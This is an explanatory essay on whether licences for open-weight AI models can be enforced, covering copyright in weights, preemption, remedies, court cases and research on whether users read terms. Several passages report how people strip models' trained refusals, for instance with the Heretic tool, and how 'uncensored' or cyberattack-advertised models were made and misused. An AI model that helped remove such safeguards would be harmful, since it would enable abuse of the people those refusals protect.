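The most natural comparison for a developer is photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had recorded the image, because he had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. A developer similarly arranges the training. It may also pay people to write example answers and rank the system's replies, to give the finished model a particular manner.

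The comparison is weak in that the photographer had a particular picture in mind, whereas a developer can't predict what the weights will be and mostly doesn't care, as long as the model works. Fine-tuning a model towards a chosen manner or viewpoint comes closest to expression, but the training program still sets the weights.

A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. The law protects a collection whose selection or arrangement is creative, even if someone else owns the items or nobody does. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically, which leaves little creative selection to protect. A carefully chosen dataset might qualify. But to extend that protection to the model, the developer would have to show that the weights are substantially similar to the dataset, and a file of numbers bears little resemblance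 to a collection of texts.

Models sometimes memorise training examples word for word, so Henderson and Lemley also consider whether a developer could write a text, train the model until it memorised the text, and claim that every copy of the weights contains a copy of its work. They find this technically dubious. Authors and publishers make the same argument when they sue AI companies, so a developer that won with it would help the plaintiffs in those cases.

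The software published with a model is much more likely to qualify for copyright, because programmers wrote it. But this software is usually simple, and users can replace it with other programs that read the same weights. Chloe's compressed model runs on free software such as llama.cpp, so her copy doesn't need to contain any of the developer's code. Even if a developer deliberately made its format hard to read, other programmers could probably work out how to read it. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that Google could lawfully copy parts of the Java interface to build a compatible system.

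The arguments against copyright protection are stronger, but no American court has applied them to weights. As *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) noted in August, there is no settled precedent, though the need for a human author makes protection unlikely. An American developer that wanted to sue would first have to apply to register the weights and state what a person had created in them. If the Copyright Office refused, the developer could still go to court, but the Office would already have decided against it.

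Trade secret law does not fill the gap, because a company that publishes a file has given up its secrecy.

### Other people's works inside the weights

Several rulings on AI and copyright concern a different question, whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In a 2025 report, the Copyright Office treated weights that embody substantial protected expression as one kind of copy that training may produce, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*.

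European courts have disagreed on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In GEMA v. OpenAI, a court in Munich found that a model contained song lyrics it had memorised, because simple prompts reproduced them. Days earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, holding that the model was not an "infringing copy" because its weights did not store Getty's pictures. The two rulings are less directly opposed than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests, because the Munich court had evidence of memorised lyrics and the London court had none of memorised pictures. The Getty ruling was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).

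None of this gives a developer rights in its own model. If weights do contain copies of lyrics, the songwriters have a claim against everyone who copies the file, including Chloe, but they have not asked her to agree to any terms about sexual images.

### Europe and Britain

European developers may also have a database right. Since 1996, EU law has protected databases that took a substantial investment to build, without requiring creativity or a human author. If weights counted as a database, their maker could stop Chloe from copying a substantial part of them.

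The EU database right covers a collection of independent items, arranged systematically or methodically, that a user can retrieve individually. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains that a search function can find any value in the file, but a single weight means nothing to a person. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes read the definition broadly, and in Verlag Esterbauer (2015) it accepted that a topographical map can be a database.

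Two other limits look harder to overcome. The court held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that the investment must go into collecting existing material, not creating new material, and training creates the weights. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, so it could help a French developer but ordinarily not Meta or NVIDIA.

British law is more favourable to developers. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a computer-generated work with no human author can still have copyright, and its author is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. For weights, that would presumably be the developer. Lawyers disagree about how such a work can meet the law's requirement of originality, and the government consulted in 2024 on abolishing the rule. While the rule lasts, Chloe would face a greater risk of a copyright claim in Manchester than in Chicago.

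### When federal law displaces the promise

Without a copyright, an American developer has to rely on contract, which preemption can also reach because it is state law. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, courts usually ask two questions:

1. Does the claim concern the type of material that copyright deals with?
2. Does it require proof of an "extra element", something beyond copying, adapting, distributing, performing or displaying that material, which makes it different in nature from a claim of infringement?

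Federal copyright law displaces a contract claim if the material falls within the subject matter of copyright and the claim requires no extra element beyond those of copyright infringement. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) reports that the appeals courts disagree about whether a contract itself counts as that extra element.

ProCD v. Zeidenberg is the leading case for enforcing a licence as a contract even if the material has no copyright. ProCD had compiled telephone listings from thousands of directories and sold them cheaply to consumers, who had to agree not to use them commercially. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings on his website. Judge Easterbrook assumed that the listings had no copyright but enforced the licence anyway, because it restricted only ProCD's customers and left everyone else free to copy the data. Weights are in a similar position,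 since they are expensive to produce, probably unprotected by copyright, and distributed under standard terms. In 2017 the law professor Guy Rub counted five federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, that generally let such contract claims proceed.

The Second Circuit took the opposite view in ML Genius v. Google (2022). Genius, which runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of violating its terms of service by taking its transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying and adaptation, which copyright law already governs, and that its terms added nothing different. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind later panels, but it followed an earlier published decision, and the Supreme Court declined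 to review it in 2023.

If weights are so functional that they fall outside copyright's subject matter, section 301 may not preempt a developer's contract claims. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned this way about ideas in Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group (2004). Henderson and Lemley think that decision contradicts the statute and hope other courts will ignore it. Most courts also apply preemption to material that copyright doesn't protect.

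### X and the "private copyright system"

In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), Judge William Alsup, a trial judge in San Francisco, used a broader theory. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, and X sued because its terms forbade this. X's users owned the posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence.

The judge asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, a test called conflict preemption, rather than looking for an extra element. He decided that it would, for three reasons. X was claiming a right to exclude others that its users had never given it. Its terms would have overridden fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. They would also have restricted the use of material, such as user names, that Congress had left free. He distinguished a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate from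 a "massive regime of adhesive terms" imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and concluded that X was building its own "private copyright system".

The ruling in X Corp. v. Bright Data goes much further than earlier preemption rulings, according to the blog Property, Intangible (2024). Rub welcomed it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. He also saw a tactical advantage in conflict preemption, which let the judge avoid the many Ninth Circuit decisions that reject the section 301 defence in contract cases. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling*, the judge also drew on a Ninth Circuit warning that companies could create "information monopolies" over data they do not own. No appeals court appears to have reviewed the decision, so it remains one trial judge's view. It still matters for Llama, because Meta's licence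 requires disputes to go to the courts of California.

Model licences share the features that troubled the judge. Their terms are the same for everyone, nobody negotiates them, and the material probably belongs to no one. Heather Meeker's blog post *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024) makes a similar point about open-source licences, which are also one-to-many arrangements, and suggests the judge's reasoning could influence the Vizio case over source code.

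### Bans on rivals and bans on images

Henderson and Lemley say that a ban on using a model's output to train a rival model is almost exactly the situation in the Genius case, since the developer does not own the output either. The ban is also vulnerable to conflict preemption, because AI companies defend their own training as fair use while denying their customers the same freedom. A court that follows ProCD might still enforce the ban.

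A ban on sexual images of real people has a better chance, because it protects privacy and reputation. The Ninth Circuit has made a similar distinction in lawsuits over people's names and faces. In Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch (2001), a clothing company used a photograph of surfers in an advertising campaign, named them, and sold T-shirts like the ones they were wearing. Copyright law did not displace the surfers' claim, because the company had exploited their identities rather than just republishing a photograph. In Maloney v. T3Media (2017), former college athletes lost to a company that only sold copies of pictures from their games.

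Conflict preemption is also less of a threat to such a ban. Judge Alsup relied on the Second Circuit's In re Jackson (2020), in which the rapper 50 Cent sued over another rapper's use of his recorded voice. The test was whether the claim served a substantial state interest distinct from those that copyright serves. Protecting people from sexual fakes clearly seems to be such an interest, and Judge Alsup wrote that state privacy laws should survive. A defendant could reply that the developer's own privacy is not at stake. Henderson and Lemley also warn that even responsible-use terms could be in serious trouble if other courts adopt Judge Alsup's approach.

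Some terms in a use policy are less safe than the ban on sexual images. A promise not to infringe other people's copyright comes close to the claims that failed in the Genius and X cases. The pass-through clause is harder to classify because it governs distribution, which copyright also covers, but adds a duty to hand over the licence. In the Vizio case, judges treated the duty to supply source code as separate from copyright largely because it was a similar extra requirement.

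Copyright and contract law therefore favour opposite types of term. To sue for infringement, a developer needs a term closely linked to copying, adapting or distributing the model. To sue for breach of contract where copyright does not protect the weights, it does better with a term that has little to do with those acts. The ban on sexual images is such a term, so it works better as a contractual promise than as a copyright condition, although the promise cannot be enforced against Chloe.

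European law has no general doctrine of this kind. Hansen, Xu and Samberg explain in *Contractual Override* that the United States lacks clear statutory rules to stop contracts from overriding users' rights under copyright law, while other jurisdictions have them. EU law lists particular freedoms, such as copying for scientific text and data mining, that no contract can remove. Outside those lists, a developer can have more freedom to restrict use by contract when the law does not protect its material. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the airline wanted to stop a price-comparison site from using its flight data. The Court of Justice held that EU database law did not prevent Ryanair from setting contractual limits on the use of a database which that law did not protect, though national contract law still applied.

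### How it comes out for Ana and Chloe

Copyright in the weights would change Chloe's position most. Copying them from the stranger's page would itself be infringement. Her ignorance of the licence would be no defence, although a court can reduce statutory damages to as little as $200 for an innocent infringer. Her liability would not depend on the images she made, so a hobbyist who used the same copy to draw landscapes would be just as liable.

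The table covers two acts, making sexual images of real people and sharing the file without its terms. It follows American law and assumes the nexus rule applies. The right-hand column shows the more likely case.

| | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana, contract formed** | Images: breach of contract. Sharing: breach of contract and probably infringement. | Images: breach of contract. Sharing: breach of contract, unless federal law displaces the claim. |
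| **Ana, no contract** (for example, the gate never mentioned the licence) | Images: no claim. Sharing: probably infringement. | No duty to the developer. |
| **Chloe, no contract** | Infringement by copying the model, whatever she makes with it. | No duty to the developer. |
| **Chloe, contract formed** (she accepted the terms on the page of a firm that republished the model) | Images: breach of her promise to that firm. Sharing: breach of contract and probably infringement. | Images: breach of her promise to that firm. Sharing: breach of contract, unless federal law displaces the claim. |

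## What can a developer do about a breach, and what has been done?

Suppose Ana's click made a contract, and she then uses the model to create a sexual image of a colleague. The developer has about as strong a claim as it will ever get, and it has her name on its list of users who accepted the terms. But it still has to find out about the image and then ask a court for a remedy worth the legal fees.

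### What has the developer lost?

Contract damages are meant to put the wronged party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If Ana had kept hers, her colleague would not have been seriously harmed, but the developer would be almost where it is now, because it has lost no sale and the file is undamaged. A court that finds a breach without a provable loss usually awards nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar.

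The developer could claim harm to its reputation. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the organisers of a disinformation campaign run through ChatGPT after it brings the company bad headlines across the country. OpenAI would have a visible loss of its own in that case, though it would have to prove the amount with reasonable certainty. A single image made by one of millions of users is unlikely to cause the developer a measurable loss.

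Meta's Llama licence requires users to indemnify Meta, meaning cover its costs, if a third party brings a claim arising from their use of the model. If the colleague sued Meta over the image, Meta could recover its costs from Ana. The clause has no effect until somebody sues Meta, and even then Meta can recover only what Ana can pay.

Courts occasionally take away the wrongdoer's profit instead of compensating the other side for its loss. In Attorney General v Blake (2000), a former British spy had published his memoirs in breach of a promise of secrecy, and the House of Lords let the government claim the royalties his publisher still owed him. American courts do this rarely, mostly for deliberate and profitable breaches where ordinary damages fall short. The remedy could matter against someone who sells fake nude images, but not against Ana, who made no money.

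The remaining option is to set damages in advance. The social network X's terms of service charge $15,000 per million posts to anyone who collects more than a million in a day. The Llama, NVIDIA and RAIL licences set no such sum. American courts generally enforce agreed damages if they are a reasonable forecast of a loss that is hard to measure, and strike them down if they work as a penalty. For a safety term, a reasonable forecast of the developer's own loss may be close to zero, so a court could treat a larger sum as a penalty.

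English law is more promising here. In ParkingEye v Beavis (2015), the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who overstayed the limit at a free car park by nearly an hour. The operator did not have to tie the charge to any loss, because it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free and the sum was not out of proportion to that interest. A developer could argue that it has a similar interest in preventing its model from being used for sexual abuse. It would have to set a moderate charge and display it clearly, as the car park did on its signs.

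### Orders to stop, and the end of the licence

An injunction suits a safety term better than damages do, because the developer wants the conduct to stop. A weak claim for money can also help the developer, since courts grant injunctions where money would be an inadequate remedy. In Beswick v Beswick (1967), a man sold his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the man's widow a weekly sum but stopped paying. Damages would have been nominal because the man's estate had lost almost nothing, so the House of Lords ordered the nephew to keep his promise.

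American federal courts often also require the party asking for an injunction to show that it will itself suffer harm that money cannot repair, a test the Supreme Court set out in a patent case, eBay v. MercExchange (2006). Register.com could show such harm because Verio's marketing was damaging its relations with its customers. The developer of an image model would have to argue that continued abuse damages its reputation, and a judge might well find the colleague's injury far more convincing than the company's.

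An injunction would bind Ana and anyone who knew of the order and helped her break it. If she ignored it, the court could fine or jail her for contempt, a much greater threat than having to pay one dollar. But the order would not bring back images she has already sent to others, and the court would learn of a further breach only if somebody noticed it.

The developer can also end the licence without going to court. Meta's licence lets it terminate the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. If copyright protects the weights, Ana needs permission for any new copy, and termination removes that permission. If it doesn't, termination only gives Meta another contract claim if she fails to delete the model. A company using the model may still take termination seriously, because investors and buyers commonly ask whether it holds valid licences for the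 software in its products.

Loss of access to the hub is the quickest sanction. The developer can remove Ana from its access list, and Hugging Face can delete what she has uploaded. This has little effect on a hobbyist, since the file stays on her disk and ungated copies are easy to find. It could hurt a company more if its servers download the weights with one employee's token each time they start, because the servers would stop working until someone found another copy. Cutting off access also works well when a cloud provider runs the model for the customer, since the provider can close the account.

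### Hacking and circumvention claims

Some lawyers have looked to statutes that do not depend on a contract, particularly for use against people who remove a model's refusals. One candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. On this theory, refusals are an access barrier, and a user who removes them gains unauthorised access to what they block. Henderson and Lemley think the theory is a stretch for open-weight models, because the developer has already given the user the whole file. The Supreme Court also held in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that someone with lawful access to information does not violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose.

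The other possible claim is under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers had asked the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption so that they could test AI models without risking liability. In 2024 the Office concluded that they did not need one, because getting around a model's guardrails is not circumvention under the section. This helps researchers, and it also removes a claim that developers might have used against everyone else.

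### The person in the picture

The colleague has suffered the real injury, but she usually cannot sue on Ana's promise because she is not a party to the licence. Most people who benefit from a contract between others are only incidental beneficiaries, with no right to enforce it. To pass the motivating-purpose test, she would need clearer wording than a use policy that mentions "others" in a long list of forbidden harms.

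Like the developer, she would also have to prove that Ana accepted the terms and that this particular model made the image. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) quotes the city attorney, David Chiu, as saying that it is "almost impossible to determine what website generated the images". Identifying the model behind the website is even harder.

She does not need the licence to sue over sexual images. California, for example, gives people depicted in sexual deepfakes their own right to sue those who make and share them, and she could claim damages for her own distress. The privity rule matters more for harms that no statute or tort covers, where Ana may have done nothing unlawful except break her promise. In those cases the person harmed has no claim, and the developer has a claim but has lost nothing.

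### What the developer can see

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can read users' requests and suspend their accounts. A developer can do neither once users have downloaded the model's weights, so the evidence of misuse is largely anecdotal, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains. Several X accounts have mentioned making pornography with altered models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" model.

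These people were noticed because they talked. The companies and researchers whose breaches have reached the press were likewise noticed because they had published a paper, posted a file or launched a product. A licence does not help the developer find someone who makes images at home and tells no one. The developer could include a right to audit in its terms, but it could hardly inspect every user's computer.

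A rough calculation shows what this does to the threat of a lawsuit. The numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the developer learns of Ana's images and can trace them to her, and a 1 in 20 chance that it then sues. Suppose also that the licence sets agreed damages of $20,000 and the court upholds them. The expected cost to Ana is the product of the three:

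0.01 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $10

If the contract sets no agreed sum and the court awards nominal damages of $1, the expected cost of a breach falls to a twentieth of a cent. Multiplying the agreed sum by ten raises the expected cost only to $100, and a court is more likely to reject the larger sum as a penalty. If the developer were certain to detect the breach, the expected cost would be $1,000, so better detection could raise it far more than a larger award could.

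The factors also depend on each other. A lawsuit can easily cost more than $20,000, so a developer thinking only of money would not bring it, and 1 in 20 may be too high. For a company with a public product, all three numbers are higher. With a 1 in 2 chance of detection, a 1 in 10 chance of a suit and $200,000 in damages, the expected cost is $10,000, excluding the company's own legal fees. This gives some support to the view of Contractor and colleagues that firms will obey to avoid litigation, but it assumes that some developer is willing to sue.

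### Llama and the Chinese military

Henderson and Lemley found that, up to 2025, no developer had sued for money or an injunction over its terms. Some had suspended accounts on hosted services, and some had privately threatened to enforce their terms, sometimes against researchers who had published results the companies disliked. Henderson and Lemley expected developers to enforce the terms that protect their business long before the ones that protect the public.

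The clearest reported breach of a safety term became public in 2024. In a June paper, six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, described building a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that the researchers had trained ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. Two researchers at a state aviation company had separately written about using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

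Llama's terms forbid military use, and Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also played the matter down. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president, called the 100,000 military dialogues in the training data "a drop in the ocean". In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company said the role of one outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in technology.

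The use was easy to detect, because the paper named its authors and their institutions. But Meta would have had to prove that somebody at those institutions accepted the licence, since they could have got a copy from the 2023 leak or a third party without clicking to accept. Meta would then have faced the immunity that American law gives foreign state bodies, which has an exception for commercial activity, and the difficulty of collecting an American judgment in China. Its loss would have been as hard to measure as in Ana's case. In the calculation above, the first factor was close to one and the second close to zero.

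Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors. A developer may waive its own terms for anyone, so the ban on military use protected the public only as far as Meta wanted it to. Henderson and Lemley prefer legislation mainly for this reason.

### The notice to Heretic

The nearest thing to enforcement of a safety term is a notice that Meta reportedly sent to the Heretic project in May 2026. Heretic is a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that removes a model's trained refusals, and the project also published altered models, some based on Llama. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's announcement, a firm acting for Meta contacted the project, which then removed all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled. AI-Radar's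 *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* adds that the notice came by email and describes the removal as compliance with the notice's demands. Both accounts come from the side that received the notice.

Neither account gives the legal basis for the demand, so the episode is hard to interpret. The most obvious candidate is the Llama 3.2 use policy, which forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures. If Meta relied on that policy, this would be a true safety case, and Meta would need to show that Weidmann or a colleague had accepted it. But the demand could equally have rested on a business term, such as the rule in Meta's licence that models built with Llama must have names beginning with "Llama". Or Meta could have claimed copyright, as it did under penalty of perjury when it asked GitHub to remove LLaMA material (Meta, 2023). AI-Radar treats the affair as a matter of intellectual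 property, but that is the site's commentary, not a report of the notice's wording.

Whatever its basis, the email got a set of files removed from the project's pages without a judge's involvement. A small volunteer project had little to gain from testing Meta's rights in court. It responded sarcastically, announcing that it was "recanting" and noting how far Llama had slipped in the public rankings. The notice also gave the project a reason to make itself less vulnerable to future ones. It kept its tool available, set up a second copy with a German hosting service and began work on ways to keep its models accessible without relying on any one provider.

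A developer can send such a notice only if it has terms to cite. A developer that releases its model under the MIT licence cannot object if someone removes the model's refusals, as long as the copies keep the licence text. Hugging Face can still act under its own rules, which prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or generate malicious code, whatever the model's licence.

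Hugging Face has used that power sparingly. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised for offensive cyberattacks, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, as did models from other accounts with similar advertising. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader is a gated download, so users must accept conditions before they get the files.

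### Cursor and Rakuten

Two disputes in March 2026 drew more attention in the technology press, and both were about credit. Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. A Cursor vice-president said that about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the Kimi base.

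The public licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* says Cursor probably exceeded that threshold. Moonshot did not complain. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement of that kind can replace the public terms, but Moonshot did not say whether this one covered the display rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor breached the licence.

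The evidence about Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, is weaker. Recording Law reports that Rakuten deleted the MIT licence file before launching Rakuten AI 3.0, which is built on DeepSeek V3. The page cites no statement from either company to support this, and it describes Rakuten's compliance as unclear. If the report is right, Rakuten broke the MIT licence's only condition. Which version of V3 Rakuten used also matters, because DeepSeek first released V3 under its own terms.

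In both cases, outsiders raised the issue after looking at a public product, and the term was one a large company could satisfy by adding a line of text. A breach of a credit rule is easy to see from outside and does the developer some measurable commercial harm. A breach of a safety term usually has neither feature, so if a developer brings a test case, it seems more likely to be about a business term, as Henderson and Lemley expected.

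### What a city attorney did

In August 2024 San Francisco sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. The complaint, which Henderson and Lemley cite, describes how the operators had adapted open models for this purpose. Licences for such models, including Stable Diffusion's, almost universally prohibit this use, but the city's suit did not rely on them. The developers had not sued, and Chiu told Mantzarlis that his office was surprised to find that nobody else had pursued the sites.

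San Francisco sued under state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, and under California's unfair competition law (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, 2024). Liability under those laws did not depend on whether an operator had clicked to accept terms, got the weights from someone else or infringed a copyright, and the city did not have to show a loss of its own. The unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation.

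Results came slowly. In June 2025 one operator, Briver, agreed to a permanent ban on running such sites and paid $100,000 in civil penalties, according to MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025). The San Francisco City Attorney said ten sites had by then gone offline or become unavailable in California, and added new sites and owners to the complaint. By February 2026 the case covered 22 sites. The city had served eight defendants, settled with two, and expected default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond, against at least three more. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, at least in California.

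The city also had trouble finding violators. When it filed the suit, it did not know who owned many of the sites, and 18 months later it was still trying to deliver the papers to one defendant. It could reach only people who offered the service to the public. Neither Chiu's office nor the developer could have detected someone like Chloe making the same images on her own computer. But Briver did pay $100,000, and no developer is known to have won a comparable sum under a safety term.

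## Do people read the terms, and does accepting them change what they do?

Developers rarely sue over safety terms, so the terms can reduce harm mainly by changing what people do before they misuse a model. Developers seem to assume that users open the terms, understand them, and behave differently because they accepted them. Any of these can happen without the others, since a user might read a rule and ignore it, or keep a short promise printed beside the button without ever opening the licence.

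Researchers have studied both questions, but mostly with people shopping for software, students joining a website, or volunteers earning small sums online. Engineers downloading models for work may behave differently.

### How many people open the licence

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

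The team's 2009 working paper, which covered a smaller sample, describes data that listed every page a household visited during one month and how long it stayed there. Under every definition of a shopper the team tried, only 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of shoppers spent at least one second on a licence page. People were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious. Open-weight models are also free, but many come from well-known companies such as Meta and Google.

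In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler used the browsing records of 47,399 households on 81 software sellers' sites to test whether requiring people to accept licence terms makes them more likely to read them. Some sellers required a click on "I agree", as a download gate does, and others only linked to the terms. The required click raised readership by about 0.36 of a percentage point, from a base of 1 per cent or less. The average licence ran to about 2,300 words, and she concluded that people skip it because they expect little benefit from reading it, not because they can't find it. Requiring a click therefore proves agreement much better than it informs users.

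Skipping the terms is often sensible. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review of research for a British government project, cites an estimate that each American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policies they encounter. The review also reports that the share of people who open terms or privacy policies ranges from under 1 per cent to roughly 20 per cent, depending on the study.

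Users may overlook even a cash reward in a software licence. PC Pitstop, a software company, once offered money in its licence to anyone who read that far. It took four months for a user to claim the $1,000, according to Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz's *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*.

Model pages may discourage people from reading the licence. In an online experiment by the law professor Zev Eigen, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Relationship between Reading the Fine Print and Performance*, people spent almost three times as long on a contract when they had less information from outside it. A typical model page has a long description, test scores and sample code, so an engineer can learn most of what she wants to know without opening the licence.

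The Queen's University audit found that open-source projects hardly ever kept a model's machine-learning licence. The evidence is indirect, but it gives little sign that engineers who choose licences for their own work pay close attention to other people's.

### What people take in

In the best-known experiment on ignoring terms, described in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 students to join. According to PCWorld, the students came from one large communication class and believed their university was working with the company. The terms of service let NameDrop share users' data with the National Security Agency and employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

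About 98 per cent of the students missed these clauses. Roughly three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" button. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but the average student spent 51 seconds on them, enough to read a little over 200 words at a normal speed.

In a 2022 follow-up with 500 people aged 50 and over, the terms required users to give up a kidney or another spare organ, and 83.4 per cent accepted, according to York University's news site YFile. Some may have seen the clause and assumed that no court would enforce it, so the acceptance rate alone does not show how many missed it. The students' reading times are better evidence. However, neither group had much at stake, and the students had reason to trust a service that their university appeared to support.

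People who open the terms often struggle to understand them. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle for software shoppers was the effort of reading and understanding a licence, since opening one took almost no effort. In the *Blind Consent?* experiments, a short, readable version of click-through terms increased the share of people who understood them and the share who refused them. A one-sentence promise on the download form, like the one in Hugging Face's sample message, is therefore more likely to be understood than a use policy several pages long.

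Not reading the terms matters less when people can guess them. Ayres and Schwartz report that users guess many terms correctly but are too optimistic about a few. An engineer who has never opened Meta's use policy would presumably expect it to forbid terrorism and the sexual abuse of children, but she probably wouldn't expect it to forbid using the model to help run a city's power grid. People are thus most likely to miss the safety terms that go beyond the criminal law, which add the most to what the law already requires.

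### Whether agreeing changes conduct

The evidence suggests that agreeing to terms can make Ana feel committed even if she reads none of them, though this depends heavily on how she agrees and what she agrees to.

Eigen (2012), in *When and Why Individuals Obey Contracts*, asked people online to continue an unpleasant task that a contract obliged them to do. They were more likely to comply if they had helped negotiate the contract, even marginally, or had noticed the term before agreeing. People who had seen the term and actively selected it complied more often than people who had no choice. Among the ways Eigen tried of asking people to continue, an appeal to morality worked best, while an appeal to legal duty that mentioned no financial penalty did poorly.

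Most gates resemble the weaker conditions in this experiment. Users cannot negotiate the terms, which may sit in a closed panel, and must either accept them all or leave without the file.

A later experiment more closely resembles a click-to-accept gate. In *An Experimental Test of the Effectiveness of Terms & Conditions*, Eigen paid 907 people $1 or $2 in Amazon credit to take a quick six-question poll in the week before the 2012 presidential election. They could then take the poll again for more money, up to four times in all. Most groups saw a message saying that nothing technically stopped them from repeating it, followed by one of several attempts to dissuade them.

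Two of the groups had to tick a box. In the group whose box read "I promise not to take the survey more than once", 77 per cent took it only once. People in the other group ticked that they had read and agreed to a set of terms and conditions and would not take the survey more than once, and only 65 per cent of them complied. Both boxes prohibited the same act, so the legal framing probably caused the difference. The highest rate, 80 per cent, was in a group shown a message that the researchers trusted them.

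Eigen also had a control group, which saw no rule, and 76 per cent of them took the poll once. Nobody had told them that they could repeat it, so this does not prove that terms made people behave worse than no terms would have. The fairer comparison is with a group that got the same hint as the terms-and-conditions group, then a plain request not to repeat the poll. Of these, 74.5 per cent complied, and the gap between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

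The groups had only about 150 people each. Eigen notes that the advertisements promised nobody would have to give a name or email address, so they may have attracted people who dislike terms and conditions. Users do have to give both for a gated download, which could make them more careful.

### Which promises work

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of such promises. In this trial of honesty oaths, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in an online sorting task and then reported their income, which the researchers taxed at 35 per cent to benefit the Red Cross. Participants could cheat by under-reporting their income. Before reporting, most of them had to agree to one of 21 oaths, 20 of which the researchers had chosen from 98 suggestions, plus a plain one added for comparison. A control group made no oath.

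Most of the 20 added a sentence to the plain declaration, "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study". The table shows some of them.

| Oath | Average share of the tax due that people paid |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| The plain oath | 85.0% |
| Plain oath, but naming the act: "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% |
| Adds "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% |
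| Adds that dishonest reporting takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% |
| Adds "I am an honest person" | 84.7% |
| Adds "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% |

Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically reliable effect, estimated at 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The oath that named the specific act worked best, cutting the share of tax lost from 21.9 to 11.6 per cent and the share of people who misreported from 31.3 to 18.5 per cent. Appeals to trust, empathy or good character had little effect. The experts who helped choose the oaths failed to predict which would work best.

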